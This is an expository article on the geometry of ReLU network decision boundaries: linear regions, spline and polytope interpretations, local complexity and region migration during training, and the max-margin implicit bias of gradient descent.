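# Why trained neural networks place their decision boundaries where they do

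## What a linear-region explanation says and what it leaves open

A neural network classifier assigns a class to every possible input, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Training sets this boundary indirectly, by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, until the network classifies a finite set of labelled examples correctly. The weights then determine the boundary across the whole input space. Many boundaries separate the same examples, and why training produces one rather than another is an open question. It matters in practice because the boundary's position away from the examples determines how the network classifies inputs outside its training set.

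Researchers have tried to explain where trained networks place their decision boundaries in terms of the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the size of the weights, the training algorithm with its starting point and step size, the data, and the architecture. The boundary is easier to describe than to explain, and there is an exact description of it for one widely studied family of networks.

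### Neurons, linear regions and borders

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function relu(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive, and then its output is z; otherwise its output is zero. A network with a single hidden layer of such neurons computes

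f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

where x is the input vector, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of neuron j, vⱼ is the weight on its output and c is a constant. In a two-class problem a positive f(x) means one class and a negative f(x) the other, so the decision boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. A network for more classes has one score per class, and its boundary lies where the two highest scores tie.

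The activation pattern of an input is the list of hidden neurons that are active on it. A linear region is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern. Within a region, each inactive neuron contributes zero and each active neuron contributes its weighted sum, so the network computes a·x + k, where a is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active neurons. The place where neuron j switches on or off is a region border. Crossing it changes the slope a by vⱼwⱼ, which is why people also call it a kink or a knot. In a deeper network the same reasoning applies layer by layer, except that the borders of later neurons bend. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes how these borders change direction only where they meet a border from an earlier layer.

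Inside one region, the decision boundary is the solution of a·x + k = 0, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a piece of a plane in three. Its orientation depends only on a, which changes only at region borders, so the boundary can bend only there. Region borders and decision boundaries are otherwise distinct, and many region borders run through areas where the network predicts the same class for every input.

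### Two networks that fit the same data

The network f(x) = relu(x1) + relu(x2) − 1 has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron switches where x1 = 0 and the second where x2 = 0, so the region borders are the two axes and the linear regions are the four quadrants.

| Quadrant | Active neurons | f(x) | Piece of the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | both | x1 + x2 − 1 | segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
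| x1 > 0, x2 < 0 | first | x1 − 1 | half-line x1 = 1, downwards from (1, 0) |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | second | x2 − 1 | half-line x2 = 1, leftwards from (0, 1) |
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | neither | −1 | none |

The boundary runs up the line x1 = 1 to (1, 0), where the second neuron switches on and the boundary turns by 45 degrees. It then runs diagonally to (0, 1), where the first neuron switches off. There it turns by another 45 degrees and continues left along x2 = 1.

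Now compare g(x) = x1 + x2 − 1, whose boundary is a single straight line. Suppose the training set consists of (2, 2), labelled positive, and (0, 0), labelled negative. Both functions equal 3 at the first point and −1 at the second, so any loss computed from the outputs is the same for both. But at (2, −2), f is 1 and g is −1, and the training data doesn't determine which is right. More data might not determine it either, because f and g are identical throughout the upper-right quadrant, so even a million examples there couldn't distinguish them.

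The same architecture, with two hidden ReLU neurons, can also produce g, as relu(x1 + x2) − relu(−x1 − x2) − 1. This form has a region border along x1 + x2 = 0, but g is the same linear function on both sides because one neuron becomes active where the other becomes inactive. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) rules out such cases by assumption. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) instead defines linear regions by the function alone, so one region may include several activation patterns.

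The linear regions fully explain each network's output at (2, −2). For f, only the first neuron is active there, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. A similar calculation gives −1 for g. Neither calculation helps predict which of the two networks training would produce.

### Splines, OpenBox and the polytope lens

Several explanations of neural networks build on this structure. One comes from the theory of splines, which are functions made by joining simple pieces. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) treats a deep network as an affine spline, a continuous function with a linear-plus-constant piece on each tile of a tessellation of the input space. The tiles are convex polytopes, which have flat faces and may extend to infinity. In the simplest kind of spline fitting, a person fixes the knots, where the pieces meet, before fitting the pieces. In a deep network, the tiles and the pieces depend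 on the same weights, so training that alters one generally alters the other. *SplineCam* (2023) uses this theory to compute the linear function of each region and draw the regions and decision boundaries exactly, without sampling.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses the region structure to explain individual predictions, with a method called OpenBox. The proof behind it starts by fixing the activation pattern, which is the state of every hidden neuron. Each neuron's weighted sum is then a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the condition that the neuron stay in its state is a linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex polytope, on which the network is exactly one linear classifier. OpenBox goes through the training examples, computes the activation pattern of each,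 and records the classifier and its polytope whenever the pattern is new.

Chu and colleagues tried it on a network with 22 hidden neurons and 20,000 training points in the plane. If the neurons switched independently, there could be 2²² patterns, or about 4.2 million, but they counted 266. Some of the polytopes contained points of both classes, and the rest contained only one class each. In a plot, the line segments from the mixed polytopes joined to form the network's whole decision boundary.

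For a trained network, OpenBox explains a prediction exactly by identifying which linear classifier applied, how much weight it put on each input feature, and which inequalities placed the input in that polytope. Chu and colleagues take the network's structure and parameters as fixed, so their task doesn't include explaining how it came to have those parameters. One of their comparisons shows that networks can be equally accurate on a task with very different numbers of activation patterns. They trained a network to distinguish ankle boots from bags in the Fashion-MNIST image collection, then trained another with the same initial layer sizes under constraints that favour non-negative and sparse weights. The first network had 78 activation patterns and the second had 3, but both classified 99.9% of the test images correctly.

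Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, brought linear regions, or polytopes, into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network performs. Researchers there often treat a direction in a layer's activation space as the unit of meaning. But scaling up a layer's activations, which leaves their direction unchanged, can switch later neurons on or off and even change the predicted class. Black and colleagues proposed the polytope as a unit that accounts for this. They give each polytope a "spline code", a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are active. Two polytopes that share a face typically differ in one digit, so their linear functions are similar unless the corresponding neuron has unusually large weights. A cluster of neighbouring polytopes can therefore correspond to one meaning.

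In the online discussion of the work, Sharkey wrote that the polytope lens becomes relevant only for what perfectly linear models cannot account for. A reader objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, including a randomly initialised one. This is mathematically correct. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, note that a ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear for any choice of parameters. Because a network already has this property before training, the property cannot by itself explain what training produced.

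A trained network can differ from a random one in how its regions are arranged, and Black and colleagues base their case on that difference. They took pairs of activation vectors from an image classifier, counted the neurons whose state differed between the two, and divided by the distance between the vectors to get a density of region borders. Borders were denser between vectors from different classes than between vectors from the same class. The difference was small but significant, and more robust in later layers. They also found a shell of dense borders around the origin of activation space that was absent in untrained networks. They expected class changes to coincide with dense borders, but when they scaled activations up, they found many class changes where borders were sparse.

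So the arrangement of regions does carry information about training, which partly answers the objection, but that information is only about the outcome. One cannot tell from the density of regions in a finished network what moved the borders or when, without also following the regions during training.

### Smooth activations and transformers

All of this is exact only for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, and most current language models use smooth ones. ReLU multiplies z by 0 on one side of the border and by 1 on the other, and this constant factor on each side creates the regions. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) multiplies z by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases, so there is no sharp border and the decision boundary can curve anywhere. *λ-GELU* (2026) counts OpenBox among the methods that depend on piecewise linear structure, and proposes a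 way to convert networks with smooth activations into ReLU networks after training.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe how far the region picture extends to transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. They prove an exact partition for a transformer with piecewise linear activations that receives a single token (a word or word fragment) as input. Attention mixes information between tokens, so with only one token it reduces to a linear map. With several tokens, attention applies a softmax function that is hard to approximate by linear pieces, and they treat its effect as a separate displacement that carries the activations from one region to another. They replace GELU and similar activation functions with ReLU approximations whose error is small on a given dataset, so the regions belong to the approximating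 network.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for a given input, a linear map reproduces the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one part in a million. Each input needs its own map, so this claim is much weaker than one about a linear region, where a single map holds for every input in a polytope.

### Why fitting the data does not settle the boundary

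A linear-region explanation leaves open why training produced these regions and this boundary when others would have fitted the data equally well. An older experiment rules out the explanation that networks can represent only simple functions, so that fitting the data forces them towards a sensible boundary. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the learning-rate schedule and other settings the same.

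A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on both the true labels and random ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons fitted 99.34% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was then 10.61%, compared with 50.51% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of random labels without any tuning for the task.

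*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why limited capacity cannot be the reason these networks do well on true labels. If they could in effect represent only simple rules, their training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. Low training error cannot be the reason either, since the networks achieved it on both true and random labels. Explicit penalties account for only part of the result. Training on randomly cropped images and adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a small gain compared with the gap in test accuracy between true and random labels.

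Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions. To build it, they choose a direction along which the inputs have different projections and order the inputs by projection. They give each input its own neuron, with a region border perpendicular to that direction and just before the input. The first input then activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on. They can set the output weights in order, each to fit the next label, because later neurons are inactive on earlier inputs. The direction takes d parameters, the borders take n, and the output weights take another n. The resulting network has zero training error, but the direction of its parallel region borders need have nothing to do with what the images show.

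A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters that many different settings fit the training data perfectly. Something other than the fit must then determine which setting is chosen, and the obvious candidate is the training procedure. Gradient descent starts from initial weights θ and repeatedly moves them a short way downhill on the loss L, replacing θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and theorists prove many of their results for it because a continuous path is easier to analyse. The implicit bias of a training procedure is its tendency to reach some perfectly fitting solutions rather than others without any explicit penalty.

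The two training points from before are enough to show an implicit bias. Suppose we fit them by gradient descent with the linear model h(x) = p·x1 + q·x2 + r. The point (0, 0) contributes nothing to the gradients for p and q because both its coordinates are zero, and the point (2, 2) contributes equally to both, so p − q never changes during training. If training starts from p = q = r = 0, every solution it reaches has p = q. Then h(2, −2) = r, which is also the value at (0, 0), so a model that fits the data classifies (2, −2) as negative. If training instead starts with p − q = 5 and stops soon after both points fit, while r is still above −10, then h(2, −2) = 10 + r, which is positive. The data, loss and architecture are the same in both runs, so the different predictions come from the starting weights. Under the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems, r keeps decreasing long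 after both points fit. If the second run continues for long enough, r passes −10 and the prediction at (2, −2) becomes negative. This effect of the loss belongs to the theory of margins.

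## Where linear regions and decision boundaries are seen to go during training

Researchers have also measured regions at many points during training, because the regions of a finished network don't show how training arranged them. The simplest measurement is the number of regions.

### Counting regions

The border of a neuron in a later layer bends, so it can cross the same line many times. In one construction, a ReLU network with a single input and 3n + 4 neurons computes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. The maximum number of regions therefore grows exponentially with depth, while the minimum is one, because a network with all-zero weights computes a constant.

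Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied where networks fall between these extremes. When they added a little random noise to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. With initial weights of ordinary size, a neuron's weighted sum can't make many wide swings within a short segment, so it crosses the threshold set by the neuron's random bias only a few times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of borders, whereas each layer of the sawtooth network multiplies the number.

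*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the result to spaces of any dimension. For N neurons and d input dimensions, the average number of activation patterns per unit volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth doesn't appear in the formula. The formula applies when N is at least d. For smaller networks the bound is 2ᴺ, the number of patterns possible if every neuron could switch independently. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and some of the networks in the experiments had as few as 60 neurons, so the evidence for those networks comes from lines and planes through the input space.

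T isn't guaranteed to stay small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while they trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the count started close to N and stayed within a small factor of it. On planes through the origin and two training images, it started near N²/2 and again changed little. In both cases it fell slightly at first and then rose. Even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, where more regions would have helped, the count stayed comparable to its initial value.

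The average distance from a point to the nearest border moved the opposite way, rising and then falling, and stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Hanin and Rolnick speculated that regions expand while a network learns general patterns and contract while it memorises individual examples.

These counts give little information about placement. In a network with one hidden layer the borders are flat, and a given number of flat borders in general position divides the space into the same number of regions wherever they lie. For example, three lines in the plane make seven regions unless two are parallel or all three meet at a point. Training could therefore move every border of such a network without changing the count. In the earlier example, f(x) = relu(x1) + relu(x2) − 1, the borders are the axes. Moving them to x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 gives relu(x1 − 1) + relu(x2 − 1) − 1. Both functions have four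 regions and separate (0, 0) from (2, 2), but the decision boundary in the lower right moves from x1 = 1 to x1 = 2.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, also argue that the number of regions is not a full description, and they measure each region's shape by its number of faces. A region can have as many faces as the network has neurons, but they found that most have far fewer, both at initialisation and after training. They attribute this to regions becoming smaller as layers are added. A region would become more complicated if the borders of several later neurons met inside it, which is unlikely when the region is small. They point out that this simplicity need not come from training. It also does not explain where the regions lie.

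### A count for smooth networks

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, extended the region count to networks with smooth activation functions, which have no exact linear regions. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Their linear mapping number estimates how many different linear rules a network uses on a dataset. For each pair of inputs, they move from one to the other in equal steps and measure how closely each output follows a straight line, using a squared correlation between 0 and 1. They average this over the outputs to get the pair's linear connectivity. They then put the connectivity values in a matrix, divide the absolute value of each eigenvalue by the sum of these absolute values, and compute the entropy S of the result in bits. The linear mapping number is 2 to the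 power S. If the inputs form c groups of equal size, with connectivity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, it equals c.

Small networks were trained on three tasks: addition modulo 31, composition of permutations of four objects, and the exclusive-or of two five-digit binary numbers. In all three, the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output fell steadily from when the network fitted its training data until it generalised. Over this period, the number was nearly linearly related to the test loss, while the size of the weights was not.

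On the exclusive-or task, the linear mapping number then rose from 15 to 20 before falling again. Liu and colleagues think the network was switching between two solutions. It could handle each of the five digit positions with three rules, by treating (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, or with four, by treating every pair separately. These solutions would give linear mapping numbers of 5 × 3 = 15 and 5 × 4 = 20. The match is suggestive, but they left examining the network's internal computation to later work. A falling linear mapping number means that the network treats more of the data alike, but it doesn't show where the network changes from one rule to another.

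### Counting borders near the data

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured where the borders of linear regions lie relative to the data. They used local complexity, which is approximately the number of these borders that pass close to a given point. To estimate it, they chose 25 random, mutually perpendicular directions and moved a distance r from the point both ways along each, usually with r = 0.005. The resulting 50 points are the corners of a cross-polytope, which is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

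The method feeds the corners of a shape into the first layer. If a neuron's weighted sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, its border must cut through the shape, and the method counts that neuron. The first layer's outputs at the corners then become the corners of a new shape, and the test is repeated in the next layer. The method is approximate because each layer distorts the shape, although the distortion was small for r up to 0.014 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 images. In a smaller MNIST network, the estimates around 500 training images followed the same trend during training as exact region counts from SplineCam.

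Their central example is a fully connected ReLU network with four layers of width 200. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Local complexity went through three phases:

- In the first descent, it fell soon after initialisation. This phase depends on the initial weights, and it was absent when they made those weights much larger than usual.
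- In the ascent, it rose around both training and test images, generally until the network fitted the training set. In the MNIST networks it could rise further around training images than around test images.
- In the second descent, it fell again around both. In this network the fall began after about 10,000 steps.

During the second descent, local complexity also fell at random points in the input space. If the borders had dispersed away from the images, local complexity should have risen at some of those points. Humayun and colleagues therefore used SplineCam to draw the exact borders on a plane through three training images. In the drawings, large regions surrounded the images and many borders had gathered around the decision boundary. The researchers call this change "region migration."

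They counted the regions exactly in a similar network whose initial weights they had multiplied by eight. After 95,381 steps, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two squares of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The density was about three or four times as high near the boundary. These counts come from one network at one step, so they can't show movement. The evidence for movement is the drawings from different steps and the fall in local complexity near the data.

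The late fall is compatible with the steady counts on MNIST. Hanin and Rolnick saw the number of regions fall and then rise, which resembles the first descent and the ascent, but they stopped training after 20 epochs. Humayun and colleagues trained on 1,000 images in batches of 200, or five steps per epoch, so the second descent in their network began after about 2,000 epochs.

A network with one input shows what region migration does and doesn't imply about the decision boundary. Suppose that the training points are −1 and 1, and that

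g(x) = (relu(x + δ) − relu(x − δ))/δ − 1

for some δ between 0 and 1. The function is −1 to the left of −δ, rises with slope 1/δ, and is 1 to the right of δ. If training reduced δ from 0.9 to 0.1, both borders would move away from the data and towards the decision boundary, and the function would become flat over a wider area around each training point. But the decision boundary would stay at x = 0. Shifting both borders to the right by 0.5 would put the boundary at x = 0.5, and the borders would be just as close to it. Region migration therefore describes where region borders go relative to the decision boundary and doesn't determine where the boundary itself goes.

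### Delayed robustness

More direct evidence about the boundary comes from adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Humayun and colleagues generated them during training with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the loss, while keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. They tried limits from 0.03 to 0.20. If a correctly classified image has no adversarial example within the limit, the decision boundary doesn't come that close to it.

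They found that robustness to these attacks often appeared long after test accuracy had levelled off, and called this delayed robustness. A ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, began to classify adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly after about 10,000 steps. After about 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images. Over the same run, the local complexity around the data rose and then fell. They also reported delayed robustness in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a 12-layer language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. For the language model, which has smooth activations, they attacked the numerical representations of the tokens and counted sign changes in the neurons' weighted sums.

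In their account, migration causes the delayed gains in robustness and test accuracy. As borders leave the data, the function becomes linear over a larger area around each point. The borders that gather at the decision boundary let the function change sharply there from one class to the other. In their experiments, the second descent always came before the gains. This is consistent with their account, but something else in training could produce both the descent and the gains. They also changed one setting at a time and recorded when delayed robustness appeared.

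| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| The same increase with random labels | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
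| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | absent or much later |

Several of these changes shifted region migration in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence for the link. None of them changed only the position of the borders, so they don't isolate the effect of migration.

A rise in accuracy under PGD might also overstate how far the boundary has moved. PGD uses the gradient to find a damaging direction, and migration flattens the function around the data, which leaves little gradient to follow. An attack could then fail even though the decision boundary is close. Humayun and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a network with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. Robustness to AutoAttack also rose during the period of delayed generalisation, which makes it less likely that the gain was only due to a weakness of PGD.

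### Whether networks always do this

The word "always" in the work's title overstates its results, and the clearest exception is batch normalisation. This common technique takes each neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its average over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the learned shift, the distance from a layer input v to the border of a neuron with weight vector w is |w·v − μ|/‖w‖, where μ is the amount subtracted. Batch normalisation sets μ to the average of w·v, which minimises the average squared distance over the batch. It therefore pulls borders towards the data, against the direction of migration.

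When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the first descent in local complexity disappeared. It rose, then fell late in training but stayed higher than without batch normalisation, and delayed robustness didn't appear. When they trained a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity around test images kept rising, with no sign of migration. They note that almost all modern, high-performing networks use batch normalisation, so the exception covers a large share of image classifiers.

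The effect of weight decay is less clear. Humayun and colleagues write that it can hasten or delay migration, depending on the amount. They say this experiment used a convolutional network and CIFAR-10, but the caption of its plots gives a fully connected network and MNIST. Elsewhere they report that increasing weight decay delays the second descent or removes it.

A later replication suggests the opposite. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) trained a two-layer network on a subset of MNIST, and the late drop in local complexity seemed to come earlier with more weight decay. The studies used networks of different depths and different measures of local complexity, so the direction of the effect remains unsettled.

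Patel and Montúfar also repeated the main MNIST experiment with four layers of 200 neurons and 1,000 images, and again saw local complexity drop late in training while adversarial robustness rose. They found some evidence of the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but describe it as limited. Fully connected networks perform poorly on those images, and local complexity takes a lot of computation to measure on them. Because the experiments measured local complexity at data points, they more strongly support the claim that region borders move away from the data than the claim that those borders gather at the decision boundary.

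Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of the three phases. They can partly explain why the borders end up near the decision boundary, since a classifier's output changes most sharply there and the knots of a free-knot spline would go where the function bends most. This doesn't explain why a network first gathers borders around the data, or why migration starts so long after the network has fitted its training set. They saw migration in networks trained with Adam and left ordinary stochastic gradient descent for later study.

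### A formula for local complexity

Patel and Montúfar try to supply some of the missing theory, using a different definition of local complexity. With fixed weights, a point either lies on a border or doesn't, so the borders have no smooth density to analyse. They therefore add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the borders slightly at random. They take the expected amount of border inside a small ball around a point x (the number of knots in one dimension, the length in two, the area in three) and divide it by the ball's volume. As the ball shrinks, this ratio approaches a density f(x). They define the network's local complexity as the average of f(x) over the data distribution.

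For a single neuron with one input, v·relu(wx − b), the knot is at b/w. If b is normally distributed around β with density ρ, the chance that the knot falls between x − ε and x + ε is approximately 2ε|w|ρ(wx) for small ε. Dividing by the interval's length, 2ε, gives

f(x) = |w| · ρ(wx)

With w = 2, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the density is about 8 at the knot (x = 1), about 1.1 at x = 1.1, and below 0.003 at x = 1.2. Doubling both w and β would leave the knot in place but make the peak twice as high and half as wide.

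The general formula adds up such terms over all neurons:

local complexity ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ]

Here zᵢ(x) is neuron i's weighted sum before the bias, and ∇zᵢ(x) is its gradient with respect to the input. The factor ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) is the density of the neuron's noisy bias at that value, which is large when x is near the neuron's border. The last factor is 1 if active neurons connect neuron i to the output and 0 otherwise, so borders that can't affect the output don't count. E averages over the data and the noise. A neuron therefore contributes most when data points lie near its border and its weighted sum changes quickly there.

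From this formula Patel and Montúfar derive three kinds of bound.

The first relates local complexity to feature dimension, measured by each layer's local rank. Local rank is the average number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes the layer's weighted sums. Local complexity is at most a constant times the sum, over layers, of the square root of the local rank, so a network whose layers have low local rank can't have many borders near the data. In a synthetic regression task, local rank and local complexity fell together late in training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer. On MNIST, local rank behaved less simply.

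The second concerns total variation, which is the average steepness of the network's output at the data, E‖∇f(x)‖ for the network's function f. Apart from correction terms, local complexity is at least a constant times the ratio of total variation to the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify a change. If that factor stays fixed, low local complexity implies that the function is nearly flat around the data, which could explain the robustness. On MNIST, with initial weights twice the standard size, total variation did fall along with local complexity. With standard initial weights, however, it sometimes rose late in training while local complexity fell and robustness improved. The bound can still hold because the amplification factor grew, but flatness around the data then can't be the whole explanation for the robustness.

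The third concerns weight size. Local complexity is at most a constant times ‖θ‖ᴸ, where ‖θ‖ is the size of all the weights together and L is the number of layers. Weight decay limits ‖θ‖, so it also limits how dense the borders near the data can be. A proof for a two-layer network shows that local complexity barely changes in the kernel regime, where the weights barely move.

All three relationships concern how many borders can lie near the data, and none of them determines where the other borders are. For the function g from earlier, with δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the local complexity at the training points −1 and 1 is practically zero because both borders are far away relative to the noise. Shifting both borders to the right by 0.5 moves the decision boundary from 0 to 0.5, but the local complexity at those points stays practically zero, and the local rank and total variation there don't change.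 An upper bound on weight size also holds for every set of weights of that size, however training reached it, so it can't describe a path that borders follow.

Patel and Montúfar argue that local complexity should fall late in training, using a result about smooth networks trained with weight decay. Late in training, the weights of such a network approach, in direction, a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Because ReLU networks are not smooth, Patel and Montúfar use this result only as a heuristic. They write that describing how linear regions move during training remains an open theoretical challenge, even for shallow networks.

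## How the classification loss pushes the boundary towards a maximum margin

Patel and Montúfar based their argument about late training on a theory of the logistic loss. The theory began with linear classifiers, where the derivation is short, and researchers later extended part of it to ReLU networks.

### A linear classifier on separable data

A linear classifier without a constant term computes w·x, and its decision boundary is the set where w·x = 0. If we multiply each training input xₙ by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result xₙ from here on, the classifier is right about example n when the score w·xₙ is positive. The logistic loss of a score u is log(1 + e^(−u)), which is close to e^(−u) when u is large.

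This loss is positive for every u, so no finite weights bring it to zero. The data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive score. Doubling such a w doubles every score and lowers the loss, so gradient descent on separable data lengthens the weights without limit. The boundary depends only on the direction w/‖w‖, so late training can move it only by changing that direction.

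Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction that w approaches. When all the scores are large, the negative gradient is approximately Σₙ e^(−w·xₙ) xₙ. In this sum, the coefficient of an example with a score of 10 is about 22,000 times that of an example with a score of 20. Once w has doubled in length, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is about 485 million. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest score affect the gradient's direction, and these are the support vectors. Since w is its starting value plus all the gradient steps, and the starting value becomes negligible as w grows, the direction of w approaches a non-negative combination of support vectors.

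This property identifies the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM):

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n

The distance from xₙ to the boundary is w·xₙ/‖w‖. If the smallest score is 1, the nearest example lies at distance 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

The full theorem is that w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where t is the number of steps, ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm comes from matching the growth of w to the size of the gradient. If w is about ŵ log t, a support vector contributes e^(−log t) = 1/t to the gradient, while an example whose score under ŵ is 2 contributes only 1/t². ŵ log t also grows by about ŵ/t per step, which matches the 1/t contribution from the support vectors. The theorem holds from any starting point if the data are separable, the step size is small enough and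 the loss has an exponential tail. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with heavier, polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

The earlier example had two training points, (2, 2) labelled positive and (0, 0) labelled negative, and a model h(x) = p·x1 + q·x2 + r in which p − q never changed during training. If we treat r as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the SVM solution is p = q = ½ and r = −1, which puts the boundary on x1 + x2 = 2, halfway between the points. If training starts from p = 2.5, q = −2.5 and r = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the model classifies both points correctly after two steps. But p − q remains 5 while p + q and −r grow like log t, so the boundary turns very slowly towards its final direction. The prediction at (2, −2) changes from positive to negative only when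 r reaches −10. This takes roughly 275,000 steps, and by then the training loss is about 0.00005.

Soudry and colleagues point out that if the constant term r is treated as one more weight, the limit minimises ‖w‖² + r², whereas the usual SVM minimises only ‖w‖². For example, suppose there is a positive point at (2, 1) and a negative one at (0, 1). The usual SVM boundary is the vertical line x1 = 1. Including r² gives w = (1, −½) and r = −½, so the boundary is the tilted line x1 = (1 + x2)/2. This line still passes midway between the points, but its distance from each is 0.89 instead of 1.

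### How slow the convergence is

Soudry and colleagues showed that the training loss falls about as 1/t, while the error in the direction of w falls only as 1/log t. Halving that error requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps, so a run that has taken 10,000 steps would need 100 million. For some degenerate datasets the rate is even slower, log log t/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period in which the norm of w increases while its direction slowly rotates.

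For the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues sped up convergence to the maximum margin, to a rate of log t/√t, by increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks.

The slow turn of w has a practical consequence for anyone who monitors a validation set, which is data held out from training. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the negative score of that example grows in size like log t, and so does its loss. The validation loss can therefore rise while the number of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

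| Epoch | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, although the theorem doesn't cover this network. Most of the fall in validation error happened before the network had fitted its training set, so a growing margin can explain only a small part of that fall.

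### From linear classifiers to homogeneous networks

The linear theorem applies directly to a ReLU network in one special case. If training changes only one layer, and after some step no neuron switches on or off on any training example, each example's score is a linear function of the weights in that layer. Those weights then converge to a maximum-margin direction. But by that step, region borders have stopped crossing training points, so the result doesn't cover the earlier period in which training arranges the regions.

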